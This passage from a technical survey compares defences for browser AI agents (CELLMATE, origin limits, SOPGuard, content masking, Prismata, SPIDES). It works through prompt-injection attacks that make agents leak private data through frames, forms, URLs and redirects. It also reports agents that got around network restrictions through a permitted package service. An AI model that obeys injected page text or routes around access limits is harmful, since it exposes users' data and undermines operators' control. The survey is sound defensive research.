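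The table assumes that the link leads to track.example and that the form contains a hidden field for monthly billing. Scripts and servers produce the remaining effects. Nobody has run INTACT on these examples, so the entries are predictions from its rules.

| Effect | Link | Form button | Scripted button |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁: visit to track.example | Foreseen from the link's address | Not foreseen | Not foreseen |
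| *e*₂: redirect to files.example | Not foreseen | Not foreseen | Not foreseen |
| *e*₃: new tab on offers.example | Not foreseen | Not foreseen | Not foreseen |
| *e*₄: invoice file | Suggested by a `download` attribute, if there is one | Not foreseen | Not foreseen |
| *e*₅: unrequested program | Not foreseen | Not foreseen | Not foreseen |
| *e*₆: billing change | Not foreseen | Partly foreseen, from SUBMIT and the hidden field | Not foreseen |

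The button in the original example is scripted, so the harness would not be able to predict any of the six effects from the labels. If the script belongs to shop.example, the button also counts as first-party and the harness clicks it without asking.

Provenance would help if a script from offers.example had attached its own function to the button. GENTREE would then mark the button as third-party, and the harness would ask the user before clicking. But many sites attach one function to a large part of the page to handle clicks on every button inside it. In that case, the button's own record might not include offers.example.

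## Checking every network request the browser sends

The labels on the scripted invoice button indicated none of the click's six effects, but a harness can allow the click and then check the requests it produces. CELLMATE, the system from Meng and colleagues, lets the agent click anywhere and decides which HTTP requests may leave the browser.

### From clicks to requests

Ordinary computers narrow the semantic gap by enforcing different rules at different layers. In an example from *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the operating system controls which files a program can write, and the browser controls which cookies go to each website. Each layer has the information it needs to enforce its own rules. A browser agent turns a plain-language request directly into clicks, with no layer in between that could enforce a rule about purchases or emails.

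Meng and colleagues argue that HTTP can serve as that layer. A request contains a method (usually GET to read and POST to submit), an address and sometimes a body with more data. For example, when a user adds an SSH key to a GitLab account, giving the key's holder access to the user's code, the browser sends a POST request to an address ending in `/-/user_settings/ssh_keys`. The request is the same whether the agent clicks a button, presses Enter or triggers a script, and it differs from the request that posts a comment.

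This makes it much more practical to apply complete mediation, the principle that every way of performing an operation must pass a check. No matter how the agent gets to GitLab's key settings, the check only has to cover the one request that adds a key. The agent that took a detour to Hacker News also had to send a request there, and the browser could have refused it.

### Side effects that send no request

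CELLMATE's premise is that every operation in a page that has side effects results in communication with the website's server. This is very nearly true of changes to a user's account, because the account is on the server. It is less accurate for effects on the user's own machine:

- **Downloads:** Saving a file that a script has assembled in memory sends no request.
- **Clipboard changes:** A script can respond to a click by copying text to the clipboard, such as a command or a false payment address. No request need leave the browser until the agent pastes the text and submits it.
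- **Links to other programs:** If a `mailto:` link leads to an email, the mail program sends it over its own connection, which a browser extension cannot check.

Meng and colleagues assume that the agent acts only inside web pages and cannot open local files, change browser settings or use developer tools. But a click inside a page can still have effects outside it, such as saving a program to disk. Companies can prevent some of these effects by blocking downloads through Chrome's settings for managed browsers.

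These exceptions are probably rare on ordinary pages. In Iqbal's crawl, 177,893 third-party elements could send a request and only 191 could hand something to a program outside the browser, although the crawl did not count downloads built by scripts or changes to the clipboard. The exceptions are more common for agents that control a whole desktop. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that includes a modified version of CELLMATE. In one set of 51 attacks on desktop agents, 30 used channels that the request check does not inspect, such as the email protocol SMTP, so another part of the defence had to stop them.

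### Sitemaps, policies and selection

A request's address is often hard to interpret without knowing the site. Meng and colleagues therefore propose that each website publish an *agent sitemap*, a list that gives a plain name to every request that matters for security. Their sample for Amazon includes these entries, where an asterisk stands for any text:

| Request | Named action |
|---|---|
| `GET /gp/cart/view.html*` | ViewCart |
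| `POST /cart*` | UpdateCart |
| `POST /checkout/p/*/spc/place-order*` | PlaceOrder |

An entry can also specify what the request's body must contain and where to find values a rule needs, such as the price. Meng and colleagues manually wrote a sitemap for 51 operations on GitLab projects. This was fairly systematic because GitLab's source code already lists which server code handles each address.

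Site developers or trusted third parties then write policies about the named actions. Each policy allows an action, denies it or allows it under a condition. For a given task, CELLMATE applies them as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's request and lists the websites the task needs. If the request names no site, as in "purchase a coffee maker", CELLMATE grants no access.
2. For each site, the model picks the smallest set of policies that permits the task and fills in any values, such as a spending limit. It receives the request and the policy descriptions but no web pages, so injected text cannot influence the choice.
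3. The user reviews the policies in a dialog and can change them. After that, they stay fixed unless the user updates them.
4. A Chrome extension intercepts each request and looks up the decision. It refuses requests to unrelated sites by default, but each site's policy includes a list of other hosts that the site's pages need, such as the server for its images.

The smallest set is well defined only if the policies are ordered by how much they allow. If one policy permits viewing a cart and another permits viewing and changing it, the first is the stricter choice for a user who only wants to look. If two policies overlap and neither contains the other, there may be no single strictest choice, so Meng and colleagues require policy writers to avoid such overlaps.

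### A purchase limit of 50 dollars

Suppose a user asks an agent to check out on Amazon if the total is at most $50. The model selects a conditional policy for PlaceOrder and sets the limit to $50. When the agent tries to place the order, the extension holds the request and runs a short function that compares the total with the limit.

In this example, the request doesn't contain the total, so the sitemap entry gives its location on the checkout page. The extension adds a script to that page that reports the total whenever it changes. The extension has to store the latest value because the checkout page is already gone when the browser sends the order request.

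The sample entry reads the total from the fourth line of the order summary. If Amazon added a line for gift wrapping above it, the extension might read the wrong amount. Meng and colleagues recommend that sites attach a permanent identifier to the total, so that the entry still works after a redesign. Zingrillo and colleagues warn that when a system reads prices from the screen, an advertisement or a review can imitate the site's own price. An identifier makes such imitation harder, but a third-party script running in the page could still change the total itself.

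A correct total does not make the rule sufficient. An agent could check out two carts of 49 dollars each and spend 98 dollars, although each order meets the condition. CELLMATE can therefore count matching requests and supply the count to the policy. If *T* is the current total and *n* is the number of orders so far, the policy for this task allows the request only if

*T* ≤ 50 and *n* < 1.

A limit of *L* dollars per order and at most *N* orders caps spending at *N* × *L*. If the order counter includes failed attempts, a declined card could use up the user's only permitted order. For a user who wants to make several small purchases within one budget, a running total of the amounts would work better than a count of orders.

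The total can also be out of date. Suppose the cart contains one item at 30 dollars, and the agent changes the quantity to two and immediately checks out. The server now has an order for 60 dollars, but the page may still show 30, so the extension would approve the order. Meng and colleagues address this by starting each action only after all the effects of the previous one have finished.

A browser can't always tell when a page has finished updating, so the remedy needs help from the website. Amazon, for instance, disables its checkout button until the new total appears. For other sites, Meng and colleagues put a small program between the agent and the browser to slow down rapid changes. This gives the page time to update, but a slow server could take longer than the program waits. They report no tests of the counter or this delay.

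### How well models choose the policies

Meng and colleagues tested how well models select policies on 209 tasks adapted from an existing benchmark, covering shopping, travel and code-hosting sites. Two researchers labelled the smallest correct set of policies for each task. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly that set in more than 94% of the tasks in every category. The lowest score was GPT-5.1's 34 out of 36 on travel tasks.

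The models were less reliable when a shopping policy also needed values, such as a price limit or a quantity. Of these 32 tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 got 31 completely right, GPT-5.1 got 27 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 26. A common mistake was leaving out a value that the request only implied. So the 50-dollar limit belongs to the harder part of the test, though the sample is small and newer models may do better.

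Some errors give the agent too little access. When the user wanted to create a board on Shein and rename it, a model selected the permission for creating the board but not the one for renaming it. This breaks the task without creating a security problem. In other cases, the model selected more policies than the task needed, which leaves extra actions available to an attacker. It also confused a wishlist with a shopping cart because the request mentioned a price.

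The user can correct such errors in the confirmation dialog, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that people may approve permissions they don't understand. Meng and colleagues wrote the policies for their test themselves, so choosing among policies from many companies could be harder.

### Twelve attacks on GitLab

For an end-to-end test, Meng and colleagues used WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks on copies of GitLab and Reddit. It has 21 attacker goals and only two user tasks per site. Its fixed attacks are also rather weak. In Meng and colleagues' runs, the attacks succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later measured a 25.5% success rate against an ordinary browser agent.

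Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE on the assumption that the attacker already had full control of the agent, because a defence can look effective against attacks that would mostly fail anyway. They wrote 12 scripts, one for each of the attacker's GitLab goals, that directly carried out the attacker's steps, such as deleting a project, adding the attacker's SSH key or creating an access token. The user's task was to comment on an issue or upvote it. CELLMATE correctly selected permission to read and write issues, and it blocked all 12 attacks.

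The test shows that the extension enforces its policies even if the model is completely compromised, which is an advantage over defences that depend on the model's judgment. But every attack required an action that the active policies forbade, so the test provides little evidence about attackers who misuse a permitted action, for example by posting a harmful comment. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's Reddit attacks because most of them involve phishing or harassment through ordinary comments.

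Zingrillo and colleagues ran a fuller comparison with CELLMATE's sitemaps for both sites. The two teams share an author, so this is not fully independent evidence. They considered all 21 attacks:

| Rule on requests | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|
| Only approved hosts | 5 of 21 |
| Approved hosts and sitemap actions | 19 of 21 |

The sitemaps were needed to stop the 14 attacks that stayed on an approved site. If the user wants to comment on a GitLab issue, for example, a rule that allows requests to GitLab also allows one that adds a deployment key. The two remaining attacks used a permitted request and differed from legitimate use only in the meaning of the text. With the sitemaps, agents still completed all the ordinary tasks in this test.

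CELLMATE adds little delay. Across 11 page loads on GitLab, the total time rose from 13.93 seconds to 14.94 with 100 sitemap entries and to 16.02 with 300, increases of 7.25% and 15%. The added time is less than 0.2 seconds per page, which is small compared with the seconds a model takes to choose each action.

### The invoice click under request policies

Suppose shop.example publishes a sitemap with separate actions for viewing bills, downloading invoices and changing billing preferences. Based on the user's request, the model selects only the first two. The site's list of other permitted hosts includes track.example and files.example, because the invoice can't be downloaded without them. The verdicts below follow from CELLMATE's design, and nobody has tested them.

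| Effect | Request | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *e*₁: recorded visit | GET to track.example | Allow, because the host is on the list |
| *e*₂: redirect | GET to files.example | Allow, because the host is on the list |
| *e*₃: new tab | GET to offers.example | Block, because the host is not on the list |
| *e*₄: invoice | Response from files.example | Allow, as part of the permitted request |
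| *e*₅: unrequested program | None | Never arises, because the page that builds it does not load |
| *e*₆: billing change | POST to shop.example | Block, because the task does not need this action |

This is much better than the action checks achieved. CELLMATE can stop the hidden billing change before the server receives the request, so there is nothing to undo.

Redirects and pop-ups need no special rules. Chrome lets an extension block a request at each step of a redirect, so if track.example sent the browser to an unlisted site, the extension could block that request. It can also block the first request from a new tab. The tab on offers.example would still open, but it would show an error instead of the page.

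Background requests are harder to check because they can combine a wanted effect with an unwanted one. In the form-button version of the example, clicking the button sends a single request containing both the invoice request and a hidden field for monthly billing. If the sitemap matches only the method and address, the extension allows both. Zingrillo and colleagues' system can also check individual fields, but only those the sitemap lists.

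Sometimes a request's fields don't contain enough information to check it. An order request may not list the products, because the server already has the cart. If the shop has added a five-dollar warranty and the total is below the 50-dollar limit, CELLMATE allows the order and the user pays for the warranty.

### Missing entries and site operators

If shop.example forgot to list the billing change in its sitemap, the request would probably go through. Meng and colleagues argue that an incomplete sitemap adds no new risk, since the user has the same protection as today, and that developers can find and correct omissions over time. That is a fair comparison with having no defence, but a user who has just approved a short list of permissions may reasonably assume that everything else is blocked.

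Zingrillo and colleagues reject any request that was not chosen from the sitemap in the plan. If the sitemap is missing an entry, a task that needs it fails, but the account is not exposed. This is safer for actions like payments, but sites change often, and a strict list could make those sites unreliable for agents.

Zingrillo and colleagues built a crawler that explores a site and drafts its sitemap, with mixed results so far. Without human corrections, its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks on various websites and 18 of 26 on a copy of Reddit. These figures cover only the operations that ordinary tasks need, so they don't show how many dangerous operations the crawler missed.

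Existing documentation is not a reliable substitute. Chow and colleagues prepared complete lists of operations for several test websites and found that the official interfaces lacked functions available on the page. The documentation also left out important rules. For example, one shop's documentation said product options could be omitted, but adding clothes to the cart failed without a size and colour.

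This depends on someone maintaining the sitemaps. Meng and colleagues expect website operators to do it to protect their users, and point out that many already publish security rules for browsers and instructions for search engines. Trusted volunteers could also help, as they do with ad-blocker lists. Zingrillo and colleagues are less confident, since some sites earn money from human visitors and may not want to make their operations easier for agents to use.

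Operators also have a conflict of interest when they cause the side effect themselves. A shop that quietly adds warranties has little reason to publish a policy that blocks them. CELLMATE trusts the people who write its sitemaps and policies, so a third party would be a better author than the shop for this kind of effect.

### Advertising hosts, WebSockets and permitted actions

Permitted hosts can still cause side effects. Meng and colleagues' sample list for Amazon includes all hosts under amazon-adsystem.com, which serve advertising. If the list for shop.example likewise included offers.example, the extension would allow the new tab, and a script in that tab could build the unrequested program without sending another request.

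A shorter list would help, but it is hard to tell from a host's name whether a site needs that host. Iqbal found that Sam's Club uses a separate domain, samsclubimages.com, for its own content. An operator who removes too many hosts will break pages, but keeping them all exposes the user's visits to many companies.

A permitted host can also receive private data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which ChatGPT's Mac app loaded an invisible image whose address contained the user's conversation. The request looks harmless because it only fetches an image, and a rule that allows any request to an image or advertising host would allow it.

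CELLMATE does not check WebSocket messages, which many sites use for live updates. Meng and colleagues explain that these messages often have application-specific formats, which makes a general check difficult, and leave the problem to future work. If a shop sent its billing changes over a WebSocket, the sitemap would offer no protection. An operator could block WebSockets entirely, but that would disable chat and shared documents on many sites.

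Even a perfect sitemap cannot stop an agent from misusing a permitted action. An agent allowed to comment on GitLab issues might post an insult or a password. Meng and colleagues accept that any permission-based system has this limit, and suggest finer policies, checks by the website or additional defences. In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) criticise CELLMATE for not tracking whether untrusted or confidential content influenced a request. Information-flow control is meant to do this, but Meng and colleagues leave it outside their design.

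A permitted server can also pass requests on to other servers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions during internal tests because a package service they were allowed to use could contact other servers for them, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*. Similarly, if an agent posts a link in a permitted comment, the site's server may fetch the linked page to create a preview, which sends any private data in the address to that page's owner. The browser never sends this second request, so no check in the browser can stop it.

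### Extension, modified browser or network proxy

The main places to check requests are a browser extension, the browser's own code, and a proxy, which is a separate program that forwards the browser's requests to the network. Meng and colleagues chose an extension because people can install it in an ordinary browser and use it with any agent.

| Place of the check | Main advantage | Main weakness |
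|---|---|---|
| Browser extension | Easy to install, and can read values from the page | Another extension can interfere with requests |
| Modified browser | The strongest control over browser traffic, with access to the page | Someone must maintain the modified browser |
| Network proxy | Still works if the browser or an extension fails | Cannot read the page, and may affect unrelated traffic |

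An extension provides complete mediation only if nothing else in the browser can change or send requests without the extension detecting it. Meng and colleagues therefore assume that no malicious extension is installed. Companies can enforce this on managed computers, but home users often have several extensions with broad permissions. A browser maker could avoid the need for this assumption by building the check into the browser.

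To work well, a proxy must be able to decrypt the traffic, and programs must have no way to bypass it. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a defence for programming agents, explains that only an encrypted connection's numerical address and port are visible at the operating-system level, so installing a software package looks much the same as sending secrets to an attacker. *AgentBouncer* therefore blocks all outside connections except those to its own proxy, which checks each request's method, address and body.

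A proxy alone could not enforce the 50-dollar limit, because the total is on the checkout page and not in the order request. An extension could send the proxy the total, and the proxy could then enforce the limit. This combination suits an agent on a remote server, where one company controls the whole machine. On a user's own computer, where the agent and the user share a browser, an extension alone is more realistic, provided it applies its rules only to the agent's session.

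## Limiting which sites the agent can reach and where data can go

Request policies like CELLMATE's require someone to work out what each request to a site does. A coarser limit is based only on the site's origin. The browser keeps a list of allowed origins for the task, and the agent cannot read or use any others. This works on sites that haven't prepared for agents. However, one origin can contain a stranger's review, the user's card number and a public comment box, and a list of origins can't set different limits for each.

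### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's version for Chrome, which Parker describes, has two lists for each task:

- **Read-only origins:** The model may read content from these sites. If a page contains a frame from an unlisted origin, Chrome leaves the frame out of what the model receives.
- **Read-writable origins:** The agent may also click and type on these sites.

Suppose an agent collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a cart at a grocery shop. If the recipe site is read-only and the shop is read-writable, a malicious recipe might still influence what goes into the cart. But the agent could not type the user's home address into the recipe site's comment box or open the website of the user's bank.

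A new site joins the lists in three steps:

1. The planning model proposes going to an origin that is not on the readable list.
2. A variant of the User Alignment Critic judges whether the origin is relevant to the task.
3. If it is, Chrome adds the origin and starts the navigation.

The URL can also leak data, because a model could write the user's email address into it. Ordinary code therefore restricts model-written URLs to known, public ones. The user can share an open page with the agent, but the agent still needs the critic's approval to add an origin.

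Google first built a simpler version that tracks only the read-writable list, so Chrome may not yet hide frames from unrelated sites.

### What seven agentic browsers allow

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in agents in January and February 2026. They built test sites with embedded frames and several tabs, then asked each agent what it could read and do. They tested ChatGPT Atlas twice, with and without its Agent Mode.

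| Browser | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
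| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

The four setups that read frames from other origins could also type into pages. An attacker who gets the model to follow an instruction can therefore have it copy private text from one site into a form on another.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated this on Atlas in Agent Mode. The user asks for a summary of a page that contains a frame from another site. The page includes instructions for the agent to add the frame's content to the summary and enter the summary into a form, which then submits itself. They also used a frame to steal content from the page around it. This second attack is more worrying because few sites let strangers embed their private pages, but many sites embed advertisements.

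OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test of whether agents follow a page's instructions, the user explicitly told the agent to follow them. Atlas did so, while the models in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet refused. A better-written injection might still get past those refusals, and the browser's handling of frames would then not stop the theft.

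Chat memory can also carry information between sites. When asked which animals a fictional Alice liked, Comet listed animals from pages that the researchers had visited in earlier tests. A site could therefore plant a false bank phone number that the agent repeats weeks later. This doesn't require prompt injection. The agent only has to read the page once, and a pop-up might be enough to make it do so.

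### Extending the same-origin policy to agents

Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* proposes a much stricter limit. The company's researchers got agents in several unnamed browsers to put data from a chat into a web address and open it, which sent the data to whoever ran the site. A list of permitted sites did not always prevent leaks. The researchers had an agent open a made-up address under wikipedia.org that began with the private data. The address did not exist, but the browser's attempt to look it up exposed the data to anyone monitoring unencrypted lookups.

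Trail of Bits would have the browser record the origin of every page and attachment that the agent's tools load, counting each file as its own origin. The number of origins in the chat then determines what the agent may request:

| Origins in the chat | Requests allowed |
|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | None |

The last rule is strict because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output. Web search mixes content from many sites, so the agent could search only before it had loaded anything else. These rules would make the recipe task impossible in a single chat. Trail of Bits presents the rules as a long-term proposal that needs more research, and reports no tests.

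SOPGuard, presented in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is more permissive. The harness labels everything the agent reads with the origin of its page, and text the agent produces from that data keeps the label. If the agent tries to write the text into a page from another origin, SOPGuard pauses and prompts the user.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often unprotected agents move private data between sites. They tested hand-written injections against BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, running GPT-5.4. The injections succeeded in 3% of runs when the data had to go from an HR portal to Reddit, but in every run for most transfers to Google Forms. Agents also leaked data without an attacker. When one page embedded another and the user asked for a summary of everything in a text box, the agent copied the embedded data across every time.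 The agent did not leak data when it visited two harmless pages one after the other.

With SOPGuard, the rate of unauthorised transfers fell to zero. Wang and colleagues report that agents completed tasks about as well as before and took 2% to 6% longer.

### Redirects and new tabs under origin limits

These limits are easiest to apply when the agent chooses the destination. In the invoice example, the agent clicks a button on shop.example, but the page and servers determine which other sites the browser contacts.

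When a page itself navigates to a new origin, Chrome sends that navigation to the critic. Parker does not specify whether the critic checks every address in a chain of redirects or only the last one, so track.example could receive the visit before any check. The origin lists also control what the agent reads and where it acts, not what a page sends. The request that changes the billing preference stays within shop.example, so an origin list would not block it.

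Under the Trail of Bits rules, the chat contains one origin when the agent clicks. A browser that applies the limit to every step blocks the redirect, so the user gets no invoice, but a browser that checks only the first address lets the redirect through. Once the agent reads offers.example in the new tab, the chat contains two origins and the agent can make no more requests. One advertisement could end the task this way, unless the harness keeps unexpected tabs out of the chat.

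SOPGuard compares origins when the agent writes data into a page. If the agent copies the user's address from one page of shop.example into a form on another, the origins match and SOPGuard allows the transfer. But if the server then replies with a 307 redirect to another site, the browser resends the form data to that site. A check made when the agent writes the data can't catch this, because the redirect happens later. The harness would have to compare the data's label with the destination again at each redirect, for instance by pausing requests through `Fetch`.

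### Hiding untrusted parts of a page

A defence needs labels for parts of a page to separate a shop's own buttons from a stranger's review. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) replaces each untrusted part with a placeholder such as "user comment". If the agent needs information from that part, it asks an isolated model, which can answer only with a number, a date, true or false, or a choice from a fixed list, so the answer cannot contain an injected sentence.

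This approach needs an honest site owner who labels the untrusted parts. Nikolić and colleagues labelled three real sites by hand and needed 15 to 30 rules for each. When a language model inferred the labels from page structure, it missed 8.5% of the untrusted groups of elements on GitLab and 5.8% on Booking.com, but none on Reddit. On ten purpose-built websites, agents completed tasks about as well with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

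Masking stops an attacker's instructions, but the agent can still receive false answers. When the agent asks whether a GitLab issue is the one it wants, a malicious issue could make the isolated model answer "true", and the agent would then act on the wrong issue. Nikolić and colleagues also limit the guarantee to honest sites. They suggest a list of trusted domains, with less reliable defences elsewhere, so a redirect to an unknown site would take the agent outside the guarantee.

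Prismata (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) needs no labels from site owners. For each button or link, a model receives only the user's task and the chain of page elements containing that button or link, and decides whether the task needs it. A second process labels the page from the outermost elements inward, so it can use a heading such as "Reviews" to mark the content below as untrusted before the model reads any of that content. Program code then removes the untrusted content or makes it read-only.

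In tests with three kinds of pop-up overlay, Prismata cut the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Task completion on ordinary pages fell from 29.9% to 26.6%.

Villa and colleagues also looked for untrusted content that contains a clickable element and has no heading or other cue before it. They found 94 cases among 90,408, and 79 of them were ordinary links. They consider these links low-risk because following a link within a well-built site should change nothing, and links to other sites fall outside the attacks that Prismata covers. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it leaves out the links most likely to cause a redirect.

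### SPIDES: labels for trust and readers

Neither masking system tracks where private data goes. SPIDES (October 2026), from Zverev and colleagues, does this with information-flow control. The user keeps a list of trusted origins, and the operators of those sites give page elements two labels:

- **Trust, *I*:** *Trusted* if the operator can vouch for the content, and *Untrusted* otherwise.
- **Readers, *R*:** the user and any origins that may receive the content. *Public* means everyone.

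On a shop's page, a product name would be labeled (*Trusted*, *Public*), a customer review (*Untrusted*, *Public*), and a saved card number (*Trusted*, {user, shop.example}). Elements inherit labels from the elements around them. SPIDES treats everything from an origin outside the user's list as (*Untrusted*, *Public*), because it assumes the user has no accounts there and so no private data.

The agent's context, meaning everything the model has read so far, has the same two labels, *I*<sub>ctx</sub> and *R*<sub>ctx</sub>. It starts as (*Trusted*, *Public*). SPIDES hides an element and gives the model a placeholder such as var_3 if

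(*I*<sub>ctx</sub> = *Trusted* and *I* = *Untrusted*) or *R*<sub>ctx</sub> ⊄ *R*.

In words, SPIDES hides anything that would make the context less trustworthy or narrow its permitted readers.

The model can use a hidden value without reading it, for example by asking the harness to type var_3 into a field. It can also pass the value to an isolated model, whose answer stays hidden too. If the model needs to read the value, it can reveal it, but the model's context then takes on the stricter label. After the model reads a stranger's review, for instance, its context stays *Untrusted*.

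Before each action, SPIDES applies one or both of two rules:

- **Trusted Action** holds if neither the context nor the action's inputs contain *Untrusted* information.
- **Permitted Flow** holds if the target origin *o* may read everything involved, that is, if *o* ∈ *R*<sub>arg</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>ctx</sub>. Here *R*<sub>arg</sub> is the set of readers allowed to receive all the hidden values in the action.

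| Action | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reading the page or listing tabs | None |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting on a trusted origin | Trusted Action |
| Clicking, navigating or submitting on any other origin | Trusted Action or Permitted Flow |
| Typing or selecting an option without submitting | Trusted Action or Permitted Flow |
| Running code in the browser | Always blocked |

If the condition fails, SPIDES asks the user. SPIDES applies a stricter condition on trusted origins because the user may be logged in there, so a click could place an order or delete an account.

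The "or" in the table means that if no untrusted content has influenced the agent, SPIDES lets it send private data to any site, because the user's task may require this. Such an agent could paste a card number into the wrong site by mistake and still satisfy Trusted Action, so the rules protect against attackers much better than against ordinary errors.

### A customer number in a redirect address

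To apply the rules to a click, SPIDES must identify which origin the click targets. In an appendix, Zverev and colleagues use the immediate target, which for a click is the origin of the element clicked, wherever the link leads. For a navigation command, it is the address the agent asks for. Zverev and colleagues leave any later navigation, including requests from the page's scripts, to the site's operator and to existing protections such as the same-origin policy.

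This leaves a gap. In a hypothetical case, the user has put shop.example on the trusted list but not files.example, which stores the shop's invoices. SPIDES has hidden the user's customer number as var_3. The shop lets both sites read that number, so the readers of var_3 are {user, shop.example, files.example}.

The agent has revealed a malicious review, so its context is (*Untrusted*, *Public*). The review contains an instruction to send the number to offers.example, which the attacker controls. In the last two rows below, the address is for a page that forwards visitors to whatever site is included in the address.

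| Address the agent proposes to open | What the rules require | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| offers.example/?number=var_3 | Trusted Action or Permitted Flow | Both fail, so SPIDES asks the user |
| shop.example/go?to=offers.example&number=var_3 | Trusted Action | It fails, so SPIDES asks the user |
| files.example/go?to=offers.example&number=var_3 | Trusted Action or Permitted Flow | Permitted Flow holds, so SPIDES allows it |

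In the third case, files.example is an authorised reader, so the first request breaks no rule. Its server then redirects the browser to offers.example with the number in the new address, so the attacker receives the number. This is an inference from the published rules, and Zverev and colleagues report no test of it. They assume well-configured websites, and many security engineers would consider a page that forwards visitors to any address a fault in the site. But the same-origin policy does not stop a redirect, so the protections they rely on would not necessarily prevent the leak.

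A harness could close most of this gap by keeping the list of who may read the customer number with the navigation and checking every redirect against it. Searching each new address for the number would be less reliable, because a server can encode it. Neither method would help if files.example sent the number directly to the attacker's server.

The original invoice click has its side effects even without an attacker. The context is *Trusted*, the button belongs to shop.example, and Trusted Action holds, so SPIDES allows the click with all six effects, including the billing change and the visit to track.example. But the text in the new tab on offers.example is *Untrusted*, so SPIDES hides it from the model, and any instructions there have no effect unless the agent reveals them. If it does, it still cannot click anything on shop.example without the user's approval.

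### The MicroNet test

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with correct labels on every element. It has 56 attacks and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving information between origins. In half of the attacks, the attackers try to leak private data, and in the other half they try to make the agent do something harmful with the user's account. The attackers' text comes from their own sites, from posts on trusted sites or from embedded frames.

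For 50 of the 56 attacks, the test assumes the worst case. As soon as an injected instruction reaches the main model, the test program replaces the model's reply with the attacker's chosen sequence of browser commands. This measures what the defence prevents when the model follows the attacker's instructions completely. The other six attacks feed the agent false data instead of instructions, and for these the test uses the models' real replies.

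The table gives the range across five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the ranges come from averaging the separate figures that Zverev and colleagues give for each kind of task and attack.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% |
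| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

SOPGuard did poorly partly because it was designed to stop leaks between origins, and many of these attacks stay within one origin or try to cause harmful actions instead. Untrusted Content Masking stopped every injected instruction, and its only failures were among the six attacks that used false data. An extended version, in which the isolated model can return free text that stays hidden, also blocked every attack but completed fewer tasks than SPIDES.

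SPIDES's effect on task completion depends on the model. With GPT-5.6 Terra, SPIDES completed about 77% of tasks, compared with 88% for the unprotected agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, it completed 67%, compared with 58% for the unprotected agent. That gain was partly accidental, because safety filters blocked some of the unprotected agent's tasks when attachments contained passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid those attachments from the main model.

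The attack score of zero also depends on an ideal human approver, who grants every harmless request and refuses every request that the attacker has influenced. Real users make mistakes, and SPIDES relies on users more often than SOPGuard does, with 1.84 approvals per completed task compared with 0.22. The result is strong evidence that SPIDES stops or flags these attacks when the labels are correct, but it does not show how many would succeed with ordinary users. The score counts only attacks that achieve the attacker's goal, so it would not include an extra effect of an ordinary click.

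### Whether the origin is the right boundary

Zverev and colleagues argue that same-origin rules are neither sufficient nor necessary for agents, and they give a case for each claim.

In the first attack, a private message on a social network contains instructions for the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. The data never leaves the site, so SOPGuard did not prompt the user, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile field because the site is allowed to read it, but blocked the click on "Save changes" because the message had made the context *Untrusted*.

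In the second case, the user wants to compare a discount on a speaker at one site with its regular price at another. The agent has to carry the speaker's name from one site to the other, which is harmless. SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs, and SPIDES did so in only four.

These cases show that origins are a poor measure of harm, but as supporters of origin limits point out, browsers already know every page's origin. Trail of Bits argues that developers understand the same-origin policy and that it has worked for decades. Parker makes a similar point about Chrome, where browser code can enforce part of the separation by withholding data from the model. SPIDES, by contrast, gives useful protection only on sites whose operators have labelled their pages.

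Roesner and Kohlbrenner take a position between the two. They want browsers to isolate agents by origin and also to track where information came from and where it goes. They object to CELLMATE because it burdens web developers and depends on correct policies. Both objections also apply to SPIDES.

| Defence | What websites must do | What users must do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Origin Sets | Nothing | Confirm visits to certain sensitive sites |
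| Trail of Bits' rules | Nothing | Use separate chats for separate sites |
| SOPGuard | Nothing | Judge each transfer between origins |
| Untrusted Content Masking | Label untrusted content, or leave it to a model | Keep to honest sites, and approve any free text the agent needs |
| Prismata | Nothing, though clear headings help | Nothing extra |
| SPIDES | Label untrusted and private content, and name its permitted readers | List trusted sites, keep accounts only on those, and judge approval requests |

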